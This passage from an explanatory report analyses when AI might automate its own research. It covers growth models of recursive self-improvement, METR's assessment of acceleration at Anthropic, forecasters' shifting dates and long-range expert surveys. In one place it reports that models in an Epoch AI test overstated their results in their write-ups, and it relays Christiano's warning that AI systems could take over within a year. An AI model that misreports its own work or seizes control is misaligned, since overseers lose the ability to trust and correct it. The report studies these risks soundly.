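Growth would still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be a million times as efficient roughly six months later, and a trillion times as efficient six months after that. The proof also assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it would not apply if some improvements took effect immediately and fed back into research.

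Ord had reached a more general result in August 2026. He uses the term "generation time" for the time one round of AI building better AI takes. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before some date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. Chalmers's programs that design faster chips for themselves meet this condition, because each round takes half as long as the last. Rounds of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, no matter how much AI improves in each round.

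The size of the improvement in each round matters far less than how quickly the rounds shorten. If they shorten quickly enough, adding the same fixed amount to A each time is enough to produce a singularity.

Growth can therefore outpace every exponential without becoming infinite. The standard equation does not allow this, because in it all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord gives a different equation, dA/dt = A × log A, which could hold if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rose. A would then grow as an exponential of an exponential, overtaking any ordinary exponential but remaining finite on every date. Such growth is rare among smooth equations, but once the generation time has a minimum, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

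Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of AI improvement can take. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. A company that sped up only the quickest kind of improvement would soon run out of gains from it. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI was shortening the rounds, continue at a very fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example at the best performance that neural networks or silicon chips allow.

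Measurements of AI's progress could not show whether a singularity lay ahead, because that depends on how the loop of AI improving AI behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, its progress would be accelerating, but even if that pattern continued forever, its capability would still be finite at every future date.

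A quantity can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, engineers sometimes measure a system by its average time between failures. If an AI's reliability on some set of tasks rose from 99% to 100%, that time would become infinite, although the AI would only have stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Efficiency, the A of the standard model, has a similar weakness. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, today's kinds of AI might still be poor at work whose quality no program can score. He also regards the model as a lower bound in another respect, because companies would be making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient.

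### Where the estimates of r come from

Past research provides a way to estimate r. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the standard equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. In a field where effort grew by 20% a year and efficiency by 28%, r would be 1.4.

Chan and colleagues cite historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to a Chinese news report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. These estimates are all above 1, but they allow very different dates. With the worked example's β and initial growth rate, the singularity comes 7 months after full automation if r is 1.9 and 32 months after if r is 1.2.

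The uncertainty around a single estimate is even wider. Li and colleagues quote an estimate of r from Chan and colleagues' notes with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. They fit a probability curve to that interval and get a 74% chance that r is above 1. When r is above 1, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. These percentages all depend on the interval being accurate.

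A deeper problem with the historical data is that while researchers were making AI software more efficient, their employers were also buying far more compute, which allowed larger experiments. If those experiments produced some of the efficiency gains, the usual calculation attributes too much of the progress to labour, and r would be lower for a company that multiplied its automated researchers but not its chips. Studying the historical data more closely may not separate the effects of labour and compute, since both grew together. Chan and colleagues build partly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, who titled their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

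More elaborate models need more numbers of this kind. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes estimates of the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to many researchers working in parallel. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of the same title objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the intelligence explosion as having become "a question of parameters", which is fair, but nobody has yet measured the parameters well enough to answer it.

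### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond it. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

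Thorstad's main reason is that research becomes less productive as a field matures. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry's research effort rose about eighteenfold. He argues that replacing people with machines would not help, because the easy discoveries would still run out.

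The standard model already accounts for declining research productivity through β. This decline rules out a singularity only if it outweighs the growth of the workforce, and the chip industry is weak support for Thorstad's argument. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 comes to about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Dividing one by the other gives an r of about 5, so a field can have sharply declining productivity and an r far above 1. Chip progress did not become explosive, because chips were not doing the research and because making them requires factories that take years to build.

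Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In reply, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the slow steps might keep getting faster, though this does not show that every step can. Even if Thorstad is right about the remaining tenth, a tenfold speed-up would mean a decade of progress every year.

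He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Ord notes that an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress in chess looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds. The standard model also measures efficiency, so it requires more research labour but not a proportional rise in intelligence.

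Thorstad's objections to the published arguments for an explosion are stronger. Chalmers claimed that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, but he supported this only by comparing Turing with an average person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant research effort. The eighteenfold rise in effort contradicts that assumption.

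Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research, and some of the evidence he asked for has since begun to appear. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finds that people are still central to the company's work. Neither result is an estimate of r under full automation.

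His best point is that the growth would have to last. An r above 1 for a few past years does not show that r will stay above 1 over the many doublings to come, and Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push it below 1. In the worked example, which holds r constant, software has to become about 370 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Nobody knows whether AI software can improve that much.

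### Dates without infinity

The model can still be useful for dating events before the infinity. The formula for T implies that the time left is inversely proportional to the current growth rate, so when progress is ten times as fast as at the start, a tenth of the original time remains. In the worked example, that point comes after 15 months, with 1.7 months left. If growth hit a ceiling the next day, the predicted date of the singularity would be wrong, but the predicted date of the tenfold speed-up would still be right.

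Chan and colleagues use the model in this way to estimate that, if research is fully automated and r holds up, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Li and colleagues show that this estimate is the sum of the first nine doubling times in a series that starts at 4.5 months. The estimate covers only the period before the singularity and does not depend on one occurring.

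A singularity does require immediate feedback. With the other numbers unchanged, a three-month delay keeps software efficiency finite, but it only postpones the point at which software becomes 370 times as efficient from 15 months to about 30.

The transition could be abrupt even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues say that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. In the standard equation, such a jump in labour produces a burst of progress whatever r is. The burst accelerates if r is above 1. It fades if r is below 1, but it could advance AI a long way before then. In either case, the date depends mostly on when AI can do the research by itself.

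## Why do some forecasters expect the decisive change in 2027 or soon after?

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecasts of when AI will be able to do its own research. Since 2025 its dates have moved later and then earlier, though they have not all been for the same milestone. In November 2026 it forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It based this forecast on measurements from inside one company and a good deal of judgement.

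### The story set in 2027

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a story, with numerical forecasts in supplements. The AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* covers the plot and how the group wrote it. In the story, AI speeds up software progress to 1.5 times what people could achieve alone by early 2026. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all coding, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

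Work on the story began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He thought that AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. His median had moved somewhat later by publication, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The authors chose the story's dates by informed judgement rather than calculating them from the supplements, which mostly explained their reasoning. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would also have meant a lot of rewriting.

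### Task lengths and the move to later dates

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculated its dates mainly from the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI. METR times skilled people on a set of programming tasks and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

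To turn that trend into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the horizon is doubling and how long it must be before an AI counts as an Automated Coder, meaning one that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The story puts the same milestone in early 2027, more than two years before Kokotajlo's new median.

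The medians soon moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported medians for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland). METR had revised its tests, and newer models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required horizon, measured at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, was not based on any measurement.

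The forecast date depends as much on whether the doublings speed up as on how fast they are now. Suppose that a model has an 80% horizon of one hour and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon must double eleven times, which takes 44 months at four months per doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, eleven doublings take 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because an AI that could always notice and repair its own mistakes could work on a task of any length. But forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up.

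The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimated in spring 2026 that for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, they were two or three times shorter than METR's. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon would become six working weeks for the easily checked tasks and about half a working day for the ordinary ones.

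### Engineers' speed-up and company revenue

By August the group had two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. It preferred the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

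Evidence for the starting value conflicts. A METR trial found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said the true figure was probably higher, because some developers had avoided the trial, or withheld certain tasks from it, when they expected AI to help. In an April survey, Anthropic employees gave an average answer of 4. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the forecast for the Automated Coder back by about a year.

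The doubling time comes largely from the same employees. Their answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because one unusually strong model had pushed up the latest answers and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices and market share as well as on what AI can do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd pointed out that Anthropic was responsible for the industry's faster growth and might slow down now that it had caught up with OpenAI. The trend cannot last long in any case, because four years of tenfold growth would turn $10 billion into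 $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement supports those dates only modestly, because the group had to judge for each method what level an Automated Coder would require. Kokotajlo's overall median became November 2027. Lifland's became January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

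The group simulates automated research to estimate when AI will progress from the Automated Coder to SAR. In the simulation, people and AI write the code for experiments, and compute limits how many they can run. "Research taste", or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much each one contributes. The results make software more efficient, which improves the next AI's coding and research taste. This is a more detailed version of the self-improvement equation. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and gets a spread of dates. In August the group added the time needed to train a new model before its improvements take effect, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

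### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the later change came from one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

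The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

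The estimate depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

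METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits METR's guess. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Staff also said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because respondents gave little thought to their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

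Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others "a road map" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

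Anthropic has partly confirmed the result. Its August risk report said that progress was less than twice as fast as before, but Rodriguez reports that METR got a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgement based partly on what it expects from its next models.

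### From a doubling to a date

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.74.) Under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the fastest among the three authors, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. *AI 2027* placed that acceleration about five months later, in spring 2027.

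A 1.7-fold acceleration of all progress is much harder to achieve than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of overall progress and works out how much faster the researchers must be:

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.
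2. Better software requires experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, the speed-up of researchers has to be the square of the speed-up in software, so about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers might need to be about ten times as fast to keep up the pace.

Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes outside. The result is close to the 12 that staff reported, but it follows from METR's estimate, so it cannot be evidence for that estimate. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a more direct calculation that supports a smaller number. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code each day as before, and he inferred from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers'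 output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and the inference assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old.

The AI Futures Project then used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | median of February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
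| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The February date is the least secure. It relies on the few August simulations that had reached 1.7, a small and extreme part of a model that had just failed. The forecasters suspected faults in the model itself but could not firmly identify them. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later. The other methods do not provide independent confirmation, because they draw heavily on data from the same company. Extrapolating the share of automated tasks has a further weakness, since the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

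All the authors ended up expecting SAR at some point in 2027. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat the best human experts at virtually every mental task, at between 35% and 65% before 2028. The milestones are easy to confuse when comparing these dates with earlier ones:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
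| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his SAR forecast about a year earlier, and Lifland moved his about three years earlier. Readers could underestimate Kokotajlo's change if they compared his August date for the Automated Coder with his November date for SAR.

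### How large is AI's contribution?

Critics have challenged both the doubling and the 80%. Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that jump leaves an acceleration of about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but readers cannot check the unpublished evidence.

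In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute alone makes progress 1.37 times as fast. Accounting for the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because experiments use compute too.

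Together, these objections make a large difference. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for half of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.2. Before the report came out, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so on this reading the report should not have surprised him much. But he disagreed. In the spring he had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong and now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely because of the report.

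### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano, who had long predicted a slow takeoff, gave three days of talks in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thinks that very rapid progress is close and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He is warning about loss of control, which could come before or after SAR, so his timeline is not a forecast of SAR.

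On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But a computer can check every step of a proof, while researchers have no comparable way to check whether an experiment is worth a month's use of a company's chips.

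Mowshowitz accepts most of the evidence but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. His view is therefore closer to the AI Futures Project's than "below 50%" and "likely" suggest. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same thing about themselves.

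### Can AI do open-ended research?

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI now writes code very well. The 2027 forecast also requires AI to acquire research taste quickly, and the direct evidence on that point is less favourable. In the spring, Greenblatt thought taste was improving much more slowly than other skills and that AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts.

Epoch AI tested something close to this skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak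 evidence of an ability to invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is consistent with agents' coding being far ahead of their judgement.

Both studies are small: the first covers one training method and the second covers two questions. Epoch AI also compared the models with a human success, a method that most human researchers would probably not have found either. The results still count against the February 2027 date, because in the typical simulation behind it, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones in these tests, but no published test shows that they are.

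Evidence from everyday work also suggests slower progress than the benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Anthropic, the company at the centre of the November forecast, has not published comparable detail, so Naam uses little of its data and cannot show whether the same gap exists there.

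The rise in benchmark scores is the best-measured part of the forecast, and public data support it to some extent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. How much AI itself contributed to the acceleration is an expert guess, based largely on evidence that Anthropic has withheld. How much taste SAR requires and how quickly AI will reach that level are assumptions.

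METR's report provides less evidence about what happens after SAR. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling in speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large gain, but the same shortage might still limit researchers ten or a hundred times as fast. SAR could therefore arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, without superintelligence following soon after.

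## Why do other forecasts run to mid-century or beyond?

Many forecasters still expect the decisive change in the 2040s, the 2050s or the next century. Some of them agree that AI may soon do its own research but think the rest of the change will take much longer. Their dates differ from 2027 mostly because forecasters date different milestones, disagree about how strongly AI would speed up its own improvement, give different weight to history, and expect different delays from factories, customers and laws.

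### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The best-known long forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. They responded in autumn 2023, so their answers reflect what the field thought a year after ChatGPT appeared.

The survey had two questions about when machines would outperform people at all work. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, the 1,714 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The other was about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 respondents to that question gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a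 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest one, which the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026:

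| Survey taken | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and her co-authors do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different forecasts. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking through real jobs may have made respondents more cautious. They may also have pictured robots when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". However, when asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own line of work, which counts somewhat against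 the robot explanation.

A smaller change of wording also moved the dates a long way. Half the respondents gave the year by which the milestone would reach a set probability, and the other half gave its probability by a set year. For the automation of all tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since 2022. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a median. Pooling the two milestones, it gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

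For the 2024 round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that they think the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, who are closest to the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses.

How a forecast defines AGI can also make its date earlier or later for reasons that have little to do with AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026. The Metaculus definition requires general robotic skill, which is hard to achieve, but not the ability to work independently on long projects, which matters more for automating research. Meeting the definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing AI research.

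### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It began with over 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that are mostly about politics and resolve within a year or so. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which 264 experts and superforecasters from the first wave took part again.

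Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

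The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Journalists could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the person who gave the median answer to one part may not have given the median answer to the other.

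The question excludes physical work, so slow progress in robotics cannot explain the late date. The wording accounts for some of the delay, since a majority of the panel might take a few years to agree that AGI had arrived, and a single occupation that was hard to automate would be enough to postpone that agreement. But the same experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability. They therefore expect about twenty years to pass between AI that can usually finish a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work. Someone who expected the first kind of AI to build the second quickly would forecast a shorter gap.

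### How strong is the feedback loop?

Other surveys have asked about that loop more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Even then, they thought progress would probably be less than three times as fast as before.

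Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate with Kokotajlo, he said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up its own development with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data, apart from what AI generates, and perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely.

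Chips and data are therefore the bottlenecks in Erdil's forecast. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up. In the model that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, a company with no extra compute would need about 230 times as much research labour to reach that speed. Automation might supply that labour, but no company has had so many researchers per chip, so past data cannot show whether the model holds at that ratio. The speed-up would also have to last while the remaining ideas became harder to find, an objection Thorstad also raises.

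If the loop loses momentum, AI companies have to wait for new chip factories and for data from the real world, which makes a median of 2040 quite plausible. Kokotajlo replied that limits such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear once automated research sped up. How much each man thinks the bottlenecks matter therefore depends on whether he expects the loop to keep going.

Their forecasts are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot, including that society needs a serious plan in either case.

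### The weight of history

A forecaster can also start from how long people have been trying. The simplest method is Laplace's law, or the rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k ÷ (n + k + 1).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt at human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5% chance of success by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 50% by 2097. For any technology not yet achieved, the rule's median date is about as far in the future as the first attempt is in the past.

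Laplace's law gives late dates because it treats each year as an equal trial, so 1966 counts as much as 2026, although researchers now have far more compute and money. More refined versions, called semi-informative priors, can count research effort or compute instead of years. Recent years then contain many more trials than early ones, and the expected date moves earlier if investment keeps growing.

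Some members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave substantial weight to such methods. Samotsvety (2023) published forecasts from eight members who met on 21 January of that year. They defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and human competitors try hard to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges think it is more human than at least a third of the human competitors. On average, the forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

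The group's average 50% date was 2041, but six of the eight gave dates from 2034 to 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. The average 90% date, 2164, comes from only six people. Two of the eight never reached 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI altogether.

The forecast is nearly four years old, and Samotsvety had already shortened its timeline sharply. Its previous estimate was a 32% chance by late 2042, and the new one gave almost the same chance by 2030. Members attributed the change partly to time spent using the latest systems, and they had come to rely more on imagining AI progress year by year than on base rates. Lifland, who contributed to the forecast, is now among those who expect SAR in 2027.

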